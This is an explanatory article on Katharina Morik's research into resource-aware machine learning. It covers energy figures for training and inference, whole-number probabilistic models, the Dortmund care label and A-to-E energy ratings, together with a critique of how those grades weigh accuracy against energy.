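# Katharina Morik on the energy use and sustainability of machine learning

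## Who Katharina Morik is and why she says machine learning must count its energy use

Katharina Morik is a German computer scientist who works on machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which a program learns its rules from data instead of being given them by a programmer. She held the chair of artificial intelligence at TU Dortmund University from 1991 until she retired in 2023. Much of her later research concerns the resources that learning programs use, namely energy, memory, computing time and communication between machines. She and her colleagues use the term resource-aware machine learning for designing and running learning algorithms so that they need less of each.

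Her early work was about language and knowledge. According to TU Dortmund, she took her doctorate in Hamburg in 1981 with a thesis on belief systems in AI, and from 1985 managed a Berlin project that built the first German knowledge-acquisition system to include machine learning. The work on resources grew around SFB 876, "Providing Information by Resource-Constrained Data Analysis", a collaborative research centre in Dortmund. It began in January 2011 with Morik as its speaker, or scientific head, and the German Research Foundation funded it for twelve years. Morik and Marwedel (2023), in *Machine Learning under Resource Constraints*, the centre's final report, count 36 project leaders and more than 80 completed dissertations. For many years, they write, machine-learning researchers could take the standard processor for granted and ignore how their algorithms ran on a particular machine.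 They say that time "is over", and give this as the reason the centre put people who write learning algorithms together with people who build small computers.

With the computer scientist Stefan Wrobel, Morik also led the Competence Center for Machine Learning Rhine-Ruhr (ML2R), which became the permanently funded Lamarr Institute for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in July 2022. Science Media Center Germany's *Prof. Dr. Katharina Morik* lists her as the institute's founding director and emerita. She continued her public work on the theme after retiring. In December 2023, she spoke on "Machine Learning and Sustainability" in a University of Würzburg lecture series (CAIDAS, *AI Talks @JMU*, 2023). Braun and Möller interviewed her for *Lessons from Resource-Aware Machine Learning for Healthcare* (2024) about her experience of combining machine learning with medical applications.

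### Training, inference and units of energy

A learning program uses energy at two stages, training and inference. Training fits a model to data, and developers do it once or repeat it occasionally. Inference runs the trained model to get a prediction or an answer, and it happens at every use.

Power, measured in watts, is the rate at which a machine draws energy. One watt over one second is a watt-second (Ws), or joule, and a kilowatt-hour (kWh) is 3.6 million watt-seconds. Energy use in machine learning varies widely. In her 2017 talk *Machine Learning under Resource Constraints*, which has the same title as the later report, Morik's example of a small device was a microcontroller that draws about 0.0048 watts. One kilowatt-hour would run it for almost 24 years. Training GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI presented in 2020, took about 1.3 million kilowatt-hours.

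Each inference uses little energy, but the total adds up. In the same talk, Morik put a Google search at 0.3 watt-hours. At that rate, a service that answered 100 million requests a day would use as much electricity in 43 days as the training of GPT-3 did.

### The argument, step by step

Morik (2025) makes her whole case in the short abstract of a book chapter, *Resource-Aware Machine Learning*. She begins with two motives. The first is that machine learning on small devices has to manage with little memory, energy and communication. This applies to sensors and machines on the Internet of Things, computers inside cars or medical equipment, and federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model without pooling their data. The second is that large models must become more resource-aware "because they consume too much". She adds that climate change has made saving resources "an urgent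 need".

The two motives differ in strength. The microcontroller in her talk runs at 16 megahertz, has 64 kilobytes of memory and lacks a floating-point unit, the circuit that calculates with fractional numbers. A model too big for it does not run at all, whereas a data centre operator with the same problem can buy more machines. Morik nevertheless holds that both motives lead to one scientific subject, namely algorithms "optimized to get along with less resources than a straight-forward version".

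There is good reason to agree with Morik about the techniques, because quantization, which stores each number in a model with fewer bits, and pruning, which removes parts of a model, can shrink both a sensor's model and a language model. The savings make it possible to run a model on a microcontroller, but a data centre operator may use them to run a bigger model.

Morik next argues that the designer must consider the hardware. In *Introduction*, the opening chapter of the SFB 876 report, Morik and Chen (2023) give the example of decision trees, models that sort an item by a series of yes-or-no tests. The trees in the example have 1,349 nodes on average. Programmers can implement such a tree as it stands or unfold it into a long chain of if-else instructions. Morik and Chen compare both versions on an ARM processor, a common type in small devices, and on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA),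 a chip whose circuits engineers can rewire for one task. They give the energy used to classify each item in nanojoules, or billionths of a watt-second.

| Implementation | FPGA | ARM processor |
|---|---|---|
| Tree as it stands | 6.84 | 105.5 |
| Tree unfolded into if-else instructions | 45.95 | 52.76 |

Unfolding the tree halves its energy use on the ARM processor and multiplies it by almost seven on the FPGA, although the tree and its answers stay the same. A model's energy use can therefore be stated only for a particular implementation on a particular chip, which is presumably why Morik writes of "implemented models" when she discusses choosing one.

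Morik and Chen also list the typical power of different processors on one optimization problem: about 1 watt for an FPGA, 10 for an ordinary processor, 100 for a graphics processor and 10,000 for a quantum annealer, a special-purpose quantum computer. These figures describe power, not energy, so a graphics processor that draws a hundred times the power of an FPGA still uses less energy if it finishes more than a hundred times sooner. Morik and Chen consider it unrealistic that their own computing cluster, which draws around 1,000 watts, would be fast enough to make up for its higher power.

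Morik also argues that, because computing has such a large environmental impact, people choosing a model should now go by "how low its resource consumption is". To "choose the one with a minimal footprint", users need comparable figures, which somebody must measure, test and report. She and her Dortmund colleagues developed proposals for presenting these figures as labels and ratings.

### A worked example: probability with whole numbers

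Piatkowski, Lee and Morik (2016), in *Integer undirected graphical models for resource-constrained systems*, carried out the design step for probabilistic graphical models. Such a model represents each variable as a point in a graph and links the points whose variables depend directly on each other. Morik's 2017 talk has a simple case: three apps on a phone (torch, rain, map), each of them on or off. The model assigns a probability to every combination x of states:

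p(x) = exp(⟨θ, φ(x)⟩) / Z(θ)

φ(x) is a list of ones and zeros that records which states, and which pairs of linked states, occur in x. The vector θ holds a weight for each entry, and ⟨θ, φ(x)⟩ is the sum of the weights whose entries are one. Z(θ) scales the results so that the probabilities add up to one. Normally the weights are real numbers, and a computer needs floating-point arithmetic to handle them.

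Piatkowski, Lee and Morik explain how to do without it in *The Integer Approximation of Undirected Graphical Models*, a forerunner from 2014. They replace the exponential function with powers of two and allow only whole-number weights between 0 and a limit K. In binary notation 2ⁿ is a one followed by n zeros, so a processor can compute it by shifting a single bit n places, which is among its least demanding operations. Rounding the weights to whole numbers loses some accuracy, but changing the base loses none, because dividing all the weights by the natural logarithm of 2 gives exactly the same probabilities.

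Prediction needs a further change. The usual method, belief propagation, has neighbouring points in the graph pass each other "messages", numbers that sum up what one part of the graph implies for the next. These numbers soon grow too large for a small processor. With real numbers a programmer divides them by their total to keep them in range, but whole-number division would turn them all into zero. Piatkowski and his co-authors therefore pass on only the approximate length of each number in bits:

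β_vu(y) = max over x of [θ_vu=xy + θ_v=x + Σ β_wv(x)]

In this formula, v sends the message to its neighbour u, and the sum runs over the messages v has received from its other neighbours w. The new method adds small numbers and keeps the largest result, instead of multiplying and adding large numbers as the original does. If two terms are 32 and 8, the exact message is 40, but the approximation keeps only 5, the exponent in 32 = 2^5. As a result, the probabilities come in coarse steps, and the model cannot express some values. Training also uses whole numbers, replacing the logarithm of a count with its bit length.

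The saving comes from using fewer clock cycles, the basic time steps of a processor. According to the table in Morik's talk, an ARM11 processor needs eight cycles to add two real numbers and one to add two integers. Multiplication takes eight cycles for real numbers and four or five for integers. The saving is smaller on an Intel desktop processor, where addition takes three cycles for real numbers and one for integers, and multiplication takes five for real numbers and three for integers.

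In the 2014 tests, the integer version ran 2.34 times as fast on the Intel processor and 2.56 times as fast on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer with an ARM11 chip. The two versions shared all their code except the arithmetic, so the comparison isolates its effect. With K set to 6, a weight fits into three bits instead of 64, which cut memory use by a factor of more than 20. In 2016 Piatkowski and colleagues reported saving half the clock cycles and using "a small fraction of memory". The energy savings in both papers are reasonable inferences from the clock cycles, not power-meter measurements.

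The 2014 paper tests the integer model's accuracy on a language task in which it divides sentences from the Wall Street Journal into phrases, with 8,936 training examples, 2,012 test examples and 22 possible labels. Averaged over the labels, the integer model lost less than 1% on the standard quality measures, though the gap was more than 5% for one label. With K at only 2, the whole model performed poorly. On artificial data, the ordinary model found the right answer in nearly every run, while the integer model's accuracy fell as the graphs grew. The 2016 paper confirms that hard cases with large errors exist, but reports "qualitatively the same results" on benchmark and real-world data. Users cannot know in advance whether they have a hard case, which is a practical reason for including testing in Morik's demand to measure, test and report.

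### Large models and the present scale of the problem

Morik devotes much less space to criticizing ever-larger models than to her work on small devices. In her own chapter, the criticism consists only of the words "they consume too much" and the appeal to climate change. She and her Dortmund colleague Jian-Jia Chen wrote that machine learning "might use tremendous amounts of energy" and that this is "particularly true for big language models such as GPT-3".

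Morik and Chen cite as evidence a calculation by Patterson and colleagues, who multiply the training time by the number of processors, their average power and a factor for the computing centre's overhead to get kilowatt-hours. They then multiply the kilowatt-hours by the local electricity's emissions per kilowatt-hour to get the greenhouse gas emissions. By this calculation, training GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, for 14.8 days used 1,287 megawatt-hours (the chapter misprints the unit as "mWh") and emitted 552 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, which works out to about 0.43 kilograms per kilowatt-hour. The same training on a cleaner grid would have used as much electricity but produced fewer emissions, so anyone who reports a footprint should state both figures.

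This is rather thin support for the criticism, because it covers only one model, now an old one, and the sum leaves out inference. Morik and Chen note that their book deals "primarily" with small devices, so the twelve years of research behind SFB 876 support one half of her argument far better than the other.

Bundesnetzagentur's *Energy and resource efficiency*, a guidance page from the German network regulator, cites the International Energy Agency's estimate that data centres used up to 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, and its forecast that their demand will double by 2030. Oeko-Institut's *AI at the expense of climate protection* (2025), an analysis for Greenpeace Germany, also forecasts a doubling by 2030. The percentage covers all data centres, including those that store photographs or process payments, so AI's share is smaller.

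These numbers also cast doubt on an older forecast that Morik and Chen quote, in which information and communication technology as a whole uses 7% of the world's electricity by 2030 on optimistic assumptions and 20% on expected ones. If data centres doubled their electricity use, their share would rise from 1.5% to about 3%, or less if total demand also grew. Networks and users' devices would then have to account for about 17 percentage points to reach 20%, which seems unlikely.

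Not all researchers who share Morik's aim consider it as urgent as she does. In a June release from Saarland University (2026), Wolfgang Maaß, who works on energy-efficient AI, called the energy consumption of AI data centres "real and growing" but "not currently the dominant climate issue". That seems fair given a share of 1.5%, but it does not answer the point about waste, since a saving can be worth making even when larger ones exist elsewhere.

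### Does the smallest footprint always win?

A more serious difficulty is that small models have not matched what large models can now do. In 2026, large models settled mathematical problems that specialists had left open for decades. A mathematician who picks the model with the smallest footprint uses less electricity but doesn't get the proof she needs. Taken literally, the rule fails for simpler tasks too, because it favors a program that gives the same answer to every question, which uses less energy than any useful model.

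Morik probably means that, among models that do the same job well enough, users should choose the one with the smallest footprint. In the abstract she compares an algorithm with a "straight-forward version", which is another way of doing the same task. Morik and Marwedel want efficiency "while keeping some guarantees of accuracy". *Resource-aware Machine Learning*, an article from the Lamarr Institute, which she helped to found, describes the goal as using less energy "while maintaining the quality of the results". The integer experiments also compare two versions of a model on identical data. The mathematical proofs are not a counterexample. If only one model can do them, users have no choice to make, and the rule applies again once a second model can.

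The condition is important, however, and it is missing from the abstract. Somebody has to decide what "well enough" means. A loss of 1% in dividing sentences into phrases may not matter in a search engine but could matter very much in a hospital.

The narrower rule also gives less support to the complaint that large models consume too much. If a smaller model does the same work equally well, the larger one wastes the difference in energy. If none does, the judgment depends on how much the result is worth, which a footprint doesn't measure. Morik and Chen report that machine learning cut the energy for cooling Google's data centres by up to 40%. If a larger model could cut it by a little more, it might well be the better choice for the climate despite its bigger footprint, because the energy it saves elsewhere should be counted too.

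How widely the criticism applies therefore depends on how much of today's computing goes into routine work, such as sorting messages or looking up facts, that smaller models could do. Morik gives no estimate of this in her abstract, and one would be hard to make because a general-purpose model is trained once and then used for thousands of purposes. Anyone who compares it with a small specialist model on one task must first decide how much of the training energy to attribute to that task.

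Researchers in Dortmund and elsewhere have begun to reduce the energy use of the large models themselves, which avoids part of the dispute. The Lamarr Institute's *Resource-aware Machine Learning* programme now includes versions of the transformer, the design behind current language models, that use fewer resources. The Lamarr Institute's *Award for sustainable AI research* (2025) reports a university prize for a Dortmund project on energy-efficient language models and their labelling. At the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, Maaß and his team aim to make AI models up to 90% more energy-efficient, according to DFKI's *Sustainable data centers*. Researchers can run the same tests on a slimmed-down language model as on the original, so they can apply Morik's rule more or less as she wrote it.

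## Labels that rate trustworthiness and energy use together

Few people who choose a machine learning program can measure its energy use themselves. Morik, Kotthaus and colleagues proposed the care label for them in *Yes we care!* (2021), which appeared in the journal *Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence* in 2022. They credit the idea to Morik. Like the washing label in a shirt, the care label gives only what a user needs to know. It grades a program from A (best) to D (worst) on reliability, resource use and other properties, and the grades are backed by tests of the program. In *The Care Label Concept* (2021), nearly the same team added more tests and extended the label to deep neural networks, the many-layered models behind most of today's AI.

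### Whom the label serves and how it works

Developers already had model cards, text documents that describe a model's training, including the data and settings. Morik and colleagues draw on these documents but write for people who want to use a model "as they use their kitchenware or electrical equipment". Unlike a model card, their label turns the description into grades that a layperson can compare, and it comes from a certification suite, software that runs the program to check whether the stated properties hold.

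The upper half of the label contains what experts know before anyone runs the program. For methods with a well-developed theory, they go through a checklist of criteria, and fixed rules turn their answers into grades for three categories. Expressivity covers the complexity of the patterns a method can represent, and usability covers, for example, how much a user has to adjust by hand. Reliability depends on how strong the mathematical guarantees for the results are. Runtime and memory get grades for how fast they grow with the size of the problem in the worst case.

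This does not work for deep neural networks, because the known mathematical bounds hardly distinguish one type of network from another and take too long to compute. Morik and colleagues therefore grade individual trained models. The upper half of the label shows the model's accuracy, size, number of operations and training energy, which they take from published results or estimate themselves.

The lower half shows running time, memory, energy and, for neural networks, robustness against disturbed images. The suite measures these on a particular machine, so only the lower half changes on another machine.

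### Training energy against prediction energy

The first experiment compares four networks that sort photographs into the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images. The oldest is AlexNet, from 2012, and the newest is MobileNetV3-Large, a 2019 design for mobile phones. Morik and colleagues ran all four on a workstation, first using only its Intel processor (CPU) and then adding a graphics processor (GPU). In the table, a GFLOP is a billion arithmetic operations on real numbers, and the energy with the GPU is the total for both processors.

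| Model | Accuracy (%) | GFLOPs per prediction | Training (kWh) | Prediction, CPU (Ws) | Prediction, with GPU (Ws) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.52 | 1.43 | 2.47 | 0.51 | 0.12 |
| VGG11 | 69.02 | 15.23 | 18.12 | 5.99 | 0.42 |
| ResNet-18 | 69.76 | 3.64 | 6.55 | 1.50 | 0.21 |
| MobileNetV3-Large | 74.04 | 0.45 | 35.13 | 1.20 | 0.17 |

The training figures are estimates. The team measured power and time over ten epochs, or passes through the training data, and scaled the result to the number of epochs in each network's standard recipe. MobileNetV3 needs 600 epochs and ResNet-18 only 90. An epoch of MobileNetV3 takes about a fifth less energy than one of ResNet-18, so its high training energy comes entirely from the number of epochs.

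MobileNetV3 costs more to train than ResNet-18 and less to use, which raises the question of when the extra training pays for itself. Morik and colleagues do not work this out, but their figures allow the calculation:

(35.13 − 6.55) kWh × 3,600,000 = 102.9 million Ws

102.9 million Ws ÷ (1.50 − 1.20) Ws ≈ 343 million predictions

With the GPU, the saving per prediction shrinks to 0.04 Ws, and the break-even point rises to about 2.6 billion predictions. The paper gives energy to two decimal places, so rounding alone could put the true break-even point anywhere between 1.7 and 5.1 billion.

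A hospital that classified 1,000 images a day on such a CPU would need about 940 years to reach 343 million. An app with a million users who each classify ten images a day would reach that number in five weeks, if their phones saved as much energy per image as the workstation did. Which of the two networks uses less energy overall therefore depends on how many images it will classify. Since a label can't include that number, it can only show training and prediction energy separately, as the care label does, so that users can work out the total for their own case.

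The break-even calculation covers only energy. MobileNetV3 is also about four percentage points more accurate than ResNet-18, so its users benefit from the extra training even if they never reach the break-even point. AlexNet uses less energy than the other three models in both training and use, so choosing by footprint alone would favor it, even though it misclassifies more than four in ten images.

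### Operation counts as a guide to energy

Counting a model's operations is much easier than measuring its energy use. Anyone can do it from the design, without access to the hardware, and the count is the same on every machine. If the count predicted energy use well, the lower half of the care label would be largely unnecessary.

The number of operations predicts energy use for three of the four networks. AlexNet, VGG11 and ResNet-18 all use between 0.36 and 0.41 Ws per GFLOP on the CPU, but MobileNetV3 uses 2.7 Ws, about seven times as much. AlexNet therefore uses less than half the energy of MobileNetV3 (0.51 against 1.20 Ws) despite doing three times as many operations (1.43 against 0.45 GFLOPs), so a buyer who chose between them by operation count would pick the one that uses more energy.

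Morik and colleagues draw the same general conclusion, but their text does not quite match their table. They write that MobileNetV3 "consumes more energy and memory" than ResNet-18, and call this counterintuitive because it performs few operations. The table shows that it uses more memory but less energy, at 1.20 against 1.50 Ws on the CPU and 0.17 against 0.21 Ws with the GPU. The saving is still surprisingly small, since MobileNetV3 performs an eighth of the operations but uses only a fifth less energy. They suspect that the cause was the plain version of the software, which nobody had adapted to the machine.

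Later work points to a second cause. In *Energy Variation in Training Modern Computer Vision Architectures*, Cortes, Juiz and Bermejo (2026) trained seven image networks for 40 epochs each, using the same 10,000 pictures and the same pair of GPUs. ConvNeXt-Tiny used 2.579 kWh and ViT-B/32 used 0.833 kWh, although their operation counts are almost equal. According to Cortes and colleagues, ConvNeXt-Tiny relies on a kind of operation that needs little arithmetic but a lot of data from memory, so the processor spends much of its time waiting while still drawing power. MobileNetV3-Large, also in their sample, used about seven times as much energy per operation as the largest network. The hardware and task differed from those in Dortmund, so the matching factor of seven is partly coincidence, but both results point in the same direction.

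The operation count is still useful, however. Over all seven networks, Cortes and colleagues found a correlation of 0.85 between operations and training energy, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relation. For predictions by image networks, *CARB* (2026) reports 0.91. Errors for individual models can still be large, because a sample that runs from tiny to huge networks gives a high correlation as long as the huge ones use more energy. *FLOPs vs Real Work* (2026) cites an earlier experiment that found a clear relation among models of one design but little between different designs. In tests of language models on programming tasks, *Beyond FLOPs* (2026) found a relation on one task and none on another, where the count assumed the longest possible input and the real inputs were often much shorter.

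Running time is a better guide to energy use. In the Dortmund measurements, AlexNet, ResNet-18 and MobileNetV3 all drew an average of 43 to 49 watts, so on that CPU the slower network also used more energy. But finding the running time requires running the model on the machine in question, and whoever does that may as well measure the energy too.

Energy measurements depend on how people use the machine. Dos Santos Ferreira, Paleyes and Lawrence (2026), in *Optimising for Energy Efficiency and Performance in Machine Learning*, made one language model 38 times as energy-efficient on the same server by processing 831 texts at once instead of one. A label that gives watt-seconds without the batch size would therefore be close to meaningless. Across five machines, from a laptop to a supercomputer node, however, the efficiency of each language model varied less than a hundredfold, while on one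 machine the smallest and largest models differed by a factor of around 10,000. A measurement from one computer therefore gives some indication of efficiency on others, at least when the models differ a lot.

### What a grade means

Morik and colleagues convert the ImageNet figures into letter grades by ranking the models on each property, dividing the ranking into quarters and giving the best quarter an A. There are only four models, so each quarter holds one and, ties aside, the grades A to D mean first to fourth place.

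Small and large gaps therefore look the same. ResNet-18 is 0.74 percentage points more accurate than VGG11, and VGG11 is 12.5 points more accurate than AlexNet, yet each gap amounts to one grade. A model's grade also depends on which other models are in the comparison. ResNet-18 has a B for training energy because AlexNet is included. Without AlexNet, it would be the best of the remaining three. Morik and colleagues acknowledge that a wider range of models would refine the ranking. More models would make the grades steadier, but each grade would still depend on the other models rather than on a fixed standard.

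This matters most for safety. Morik and colleagues tested robustness with corrupted images, sequences of slightly changing images, and noise that an attacker might add. ResNet-18 received grades of C and D, while MobileNetV3 received A and B. The team advises against using ResNet-18 where safety is at stake, but in the test with image sequences it changed its answer from one image to the next in 8% of cases, compared with 7% for MobileNetV3. That difference is too small to make one model dangerous and the other safe. The team also advises against deep neural networks in general for safety-critical uses, which is sensible, but readers could not infer that advice from a label with an A on it.

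Users have noticed the problem. In *Bridging the Communication Gap*, Fischer, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 practitioners about later Dortmund labels, which also grade models by comparison. One, a cloud engineer, asked, "what does it mean for me when it is green?" Others wanted to know how much accuracy and energy each counted towards the overall grade.

### Exact and approximate answers in Markov random fields

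The second experiment concerns Markov random fields, probabilistic graphical models whose links have no direction. Morik's example of three phone apps is one.

The hard part is computing an answer from such a model, such as the probability that one particular variable is "on". In principle, a program has to add up the probabilities of all combinations in which that variable is on. Three apps have eight combinations, while a 14 by 14 grid of on/off variables, which Morik and colleagues use in their tests, has about 10⁵⁹.

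The junction tree algorithm gets the exact answer with less work by merging the variables into overlapping clusters that form a tree and passing sums from one cluster to the next. It needs a table of every combination of states in a cluster. On a square grid, the clusters grow with the side length, so each additional row and column roughly doubles the largest table. Loopy belief propagation avoids these tables by having neighbouring points exchange messages until the messages stop changing. In a graph with loops, a point's own message can come back to it and be counted as new evidence, so the answer may be wrong, and sometimes the messages never stop changing.

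| Property | Junction tree | Belief propagation |
|---|---|---|
| Expressivity | A | A |
| Usability | B | C |
| Reliability | A | D |
| Growth of runtime and memory | D | Frugal, at most quadratic |

Both columns use the same model, so their grades for expressivity are equal. Belief propagation loses a grade for usability because the user has to decide when the messages have converged. The integer models, which are some of the most energy-efficient work from Dortmund, use belief propagation even though it has the lowest grade for reliability.

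Two kinds of test check whether a program matches the theory. For the resource claims, the suite runs the program on grids from 2 by 2 to 15 by 15 and records time and memory. It then fits a straight line, a quadratic curve and an exponential curve to the measurements and checks whether the best fit is the growth that theory predicts. If a program's resource use should grow quadratically but grows exponentially, the program contains a mistake or a wasteful shortcut. The software that Morik and colleagues examined passed all these checks. They also found that belief propagation took more time and memory with the GPU than without it, because on such small grids the overhead of copying the data outweighs the savings from faster arithmetic.

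The reliability test, the probability recovery check, starts from a model with known weights. The suite computes the correct probabilities for each variable with the junction tree algorithm, asks the program under test for its own, and measures the distance between the two by the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

D(p‖q) = Σ p · ln(p/q)

The divergence is zero if the probabilities p and q agree, and it grows the further apart they are. The program passes only if the divergence is below 0.01 for every variable. If the correct probability is 90% and the program outputs 80%, the divergence is 0.037, so the program fails. Morik and colleagues report in the companion paper that belief propagation often failed their reliability tests, as one would expect from the D.

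The check requires the exact answer for comparison, so it can run only on graphs small enough for the junction tree algorithm, where users have little need for an approximation. The error of belief propagation on a 1,000 by 1,000 grid remains unknown. The D rating is useful there because it comes from theory and does not depend on the check.

### Does efficiency belong to trustworthiness?

Morik and her colleagues place the care label under both trustworthy AI and Green AI. Trustworthy AI is AI whose properties users have good reason to rely on, and Green AI is research that treats efficiency as a measure of success alongside accuracy. Fischer, Liebig and Morik (2024) again call for reports on models to serve both aims in *Towards More Sustainable and Trustworthy Reporting in Machine Learning*.

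On the weaker reading, energy use is one more property that a supplier can state correctly or incorrectly. Someone who builds a sensor to run for five years on one battery relies on the stated energy use just as much as on the stated accuracy. The certification suite makes such statements checkable, which gives users a reason to trust them. The two experiments support this well by showing that figures taken from the design alone can be off by a factor of seven, and that a program's promised growth in time and memory can be tested.

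A frugal system is not necessarily more trustworthy. In Markov random fields, belief propagation saves resources by giving up the guarantee of a correct answer. But saving energy does not always make a system less reliable. MobileNetV3 used less energy per prediction than ResNet-18 and also did better in the robustness tests. An efficient system may or may not be reliable, which is a good argument for printing both ratings on the same label.

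The stronger reading does hold in one situation, when computing resources are limited. The junction tree algorithm's A rating assumes that it finishes. On a device with too little memory it returns no answer, so an approximate algorithm that does finish is more dependable. On the small devices Morik worked on for most of her later career, staying within the available resources is part of working reliably, while in a data centre it mainly affects running costs.

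Whether labels make people trust a system is less certain. One of the 16 practitioners expected the label to help because professionals had approved it. Another doubted that performance figures could settle a question of trust, and a third preferred to test models himself. Nearly half worried that whoever issued the labels might be biased. Fischer and colleagues also cite two earlier studies of trust seals for AI, one of which found a positive effect and the other none. A critical buyer would consider these mixed results appropriate, since a label with a D for reliability ought to lower trust.

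The interviews provide somewhat better evidence that the labels draw attention to energy use. The practitioners hardly mentioned energy when talking generally about their work, but when shown the labels, they named it and accuracy as the most important properties. However, the interviewers had asked them to rate the properties on the label, and five of the 16 practitioners were former colleagues of the researchers, so it is unclear whether they would choose a different model at work.

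The Dortmund group has since dropped much of the theoretical half of its label. Fischer (2025) explains why in *Advancing the Sustainability of Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*. Experts would have had to judge every method and every combination of its parts, a task that "explodes in complexity" with deep neural networks, whose possible designs are endless. Since almost all AI services now in use are such networks, Fischer considers comparing their theoretical properties somewhat irrelevant anyway. The group's later labels, including an energy label with grades from A to E, rely on measurements alone.

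That was probably unavoidable, but it removed the part of the label based on theory, which had shown most clearly what users give up to save energy. The D for belief propagation came from that part. A label with only measurements would show users how much energy the method saves, but they would learn about the missing guarantee only if somebody had thought to test for it.

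## Energy ratings for common learning methods

In *A Unified Framework for Assessing Energy Efficiency of Machine Learning*, Fischer, Jakobs, Mücke and Morik (2022) compare every model with one chosen reference, whereas the care label ranks neural networks against each other. They tried their method on more than 20 image-recognition models and several kinds of hardware, and turned the results into an energy label graded from A to E, like the EU label on a washing machine. The first author, Raphael Fischer, worked in Morik's group in Dortmund. Morik co-wrote the papers on the rating from 2022 to 2024, but not his later work on labels and measurement.

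### How the rating works

Each rating covers one model that does one task on one data set, with particular hardware and software. Fischer and his co-authors measure properties such as accuracy, file size and energy, and convert each into an index:

ιᵢ(X) = (μᵢ(X) / μᵢ(R))^σᵢ

Here μᵢ(X) is the value of property i for the model X, and μᵢ(R) is the value for the reference model R on the same machine. The exponent σᵢ is +1 if more is better, as with accuracy, and −1 if less is better, as with energy. A higher index ιᵢ always means a better result, and the reference model scores 1 on every property. In an example from the Lamarr Institute's *How can we analyze the energy efficiency of Machine Learning models?*, a model with half the reference's parameters scores 2 for size, and if it is also 20% less accurate, it scores 0.8 for accuracy.

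Fixed boundaries divide the index scale into grades A to E. The overall grade on the label is the weighted median of a model's grades. To find it, the team sorts the grades from best to worst and adds up the weights of the properties until they reach half of the total, then takes the grade at that point. The team gives lower weights to properties that rise and fall together, such as energy and running time, so that they don't dominate the result.

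### One hundred experiments

In *Energy Efficiency Considerations for Popular AI Benchmarks*, Fischer, Jakobs and Morik (2023) applied the rating to ten learning methods from scikit-learn, a free software library. Most are older and simpler than today's large neural networks. They include linear models, which add up weighted inputs to reach a decision; random forests, in which many decision trees vote; and a small neural network called a multilayer perceptron. The team tested each method on ten data sets, for a total of 100 experiments. In each experiment, they tried 50 random settings, training five times with each, and then rated the final model's predictions on the quarter of the data held out from training. The ratings do not include the 25,000 training runs used to search for settings.

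All experiments ran on a PC with an Intel Xeon processor. The team estimated energy use with RAPL, an Intel interface. According to *Calculating Software's Energy Use and Carbon Emissions* (2025), RAPL covers the processor, its built-in graphics and the memory.

Eight properties count towards the grade, in three groups of equal weight. Complexity consists of the number of parameters (0.4), file size (0.3) and arithmetic operations (0.3). Resource use consists of energy (0.6) and running time (0.4). Quality consists of two measures of accuracy (0.3 and 0.2) and the F1 score (0.5), which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of the items put into a class that belong there, and recall is the share of the class's items that the program found:

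F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The table shows the method with the best overall grade on each data set. The last column gives each F1 score divided by its index.

| Data set | Method | Grade | Energy (Ws) | Energy index | F1 (%) | F1 of reference (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covertype | Logistic regression | B | 5.734 | 1.341 | 72.3 | 70.0 |
| MNIST | Ridge regression | A | 4.297 | 3.891 | 85.3 | 93.6 |
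| 20 Newsgroups | Logistic regression | A | 5.447 | 12.21 | 79.1 | 53.9 |
| SpeedDating | Logistic regression | B | 0.371 | 2.626 | 84.5 | 84.4 |
| LFW People | Multilayer perceptron | A | 8.978 | 4.927 | 23.1 | 13.2 |
| Phoneme | Linear model (SGD) | A | 1.046 | 1.867 | 75.2 | 86.3 |
| LFW Pairs | Linear model (SGD) | A | 0.931 | 2.397 | 52.9 | 58.0 |
| German Credit | Linear model (SGD) | A | 0.303 | 1.218 | 77.6 | 75.6 |
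| Blood Transfusion | Linear model (SGD) | B | 2.420 | 1.082 | 75.9 | 75.4 |
| Olivetti faces | Random forest | B | 1.930 | 1.755 | 93.0 | 86.0 |

Fischer, Jakobs and Morik conclude that there is no "master of all", although some methods, especially linear ones, are more likely to get a good grade. Linear models came first on eight of the ten data sets. The two exceptions, LFW People and Olivetti faces, both require recognizing individual people in photographs.

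These grades apply to the standard scikit-learn versions, and a better version of a method can need fewer resources. In his 2023 slides *Resource Aware Machine Learning@Lamarr*, Buschjäger presents a technique he developed with Morik that removes superfluous trees from a random forest and readjusts the rest. On one data set, it shrank the forest from 25 megabytes to 0.06, while accuracy rose from 86.8% to 87.3%. A developer who ruled out random forests because of their grade would miss this smaller version.

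### An A for a weak classifier

MNIST is a collection of 70,000 handwritten digits, so the quarter used for testing contains 17,500. Ridge regression, a linear model, used 4.297 Ws to classify them and got an index of 3.891, so the reference used about 16.7 Ws. Its F1 score was 85.3%, against about 93.6% for the reference. The ten digits are roughly equally common in MNIST, so the F1 score is close to the share of digits read correctly. Ridge regression therefore saved about 12.4 Ws, enough to run a 10-watt lamp for a little over a second, and misread around 1,450 more digits. In a job such as sorting mail, that saving would hardly justify the extra errors.

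The A follows from the weights, which add up to 3. Properties with a combined weight of 1.5 therefore decide the overall grade. Complexity and resource use have a combined weight of 2, so a model with an A for all of those properties gets an A overall, however badly it classifies.

The index also makes differences in quality look small. An F1 score cannot exceed 100%, so no model's F1 index on MNIST can exceed 1.07, whereas the energy index has no upper limit. If the team had measured the shortfall from 100% instead, ridge regression, with a shortfall of 14.7% against the reference's 6.4%, would have scored 0.43 rather than 0.91.

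LFW Pairs, where the program decides whether two photographs show the same person, is a worse case. The A-rated linear model reached an F1 score of 52.9%, barely better than tossing a coin if both answers are equally common. Three of the six A grades went to methods with a lower F1 score than the reference, which the team had chosen to be mediocre. All four B-rated methods scored higher than their reference.

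As with the rule of the smallest footprint, it would make more sense to require a minimum quality and compare energy only among the models that reach it. Lamp labels work roughly this way. Klesel and Messer (2026) point out in *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?* that a buyer who needs 1,000 lumens can get them from an incandescent bulb at about 75 watts or an LED at about 11. A minimum would exclude some models that miss it by a trivial margin, but giving an A to a model that barely beats guessing is a bigger problem.

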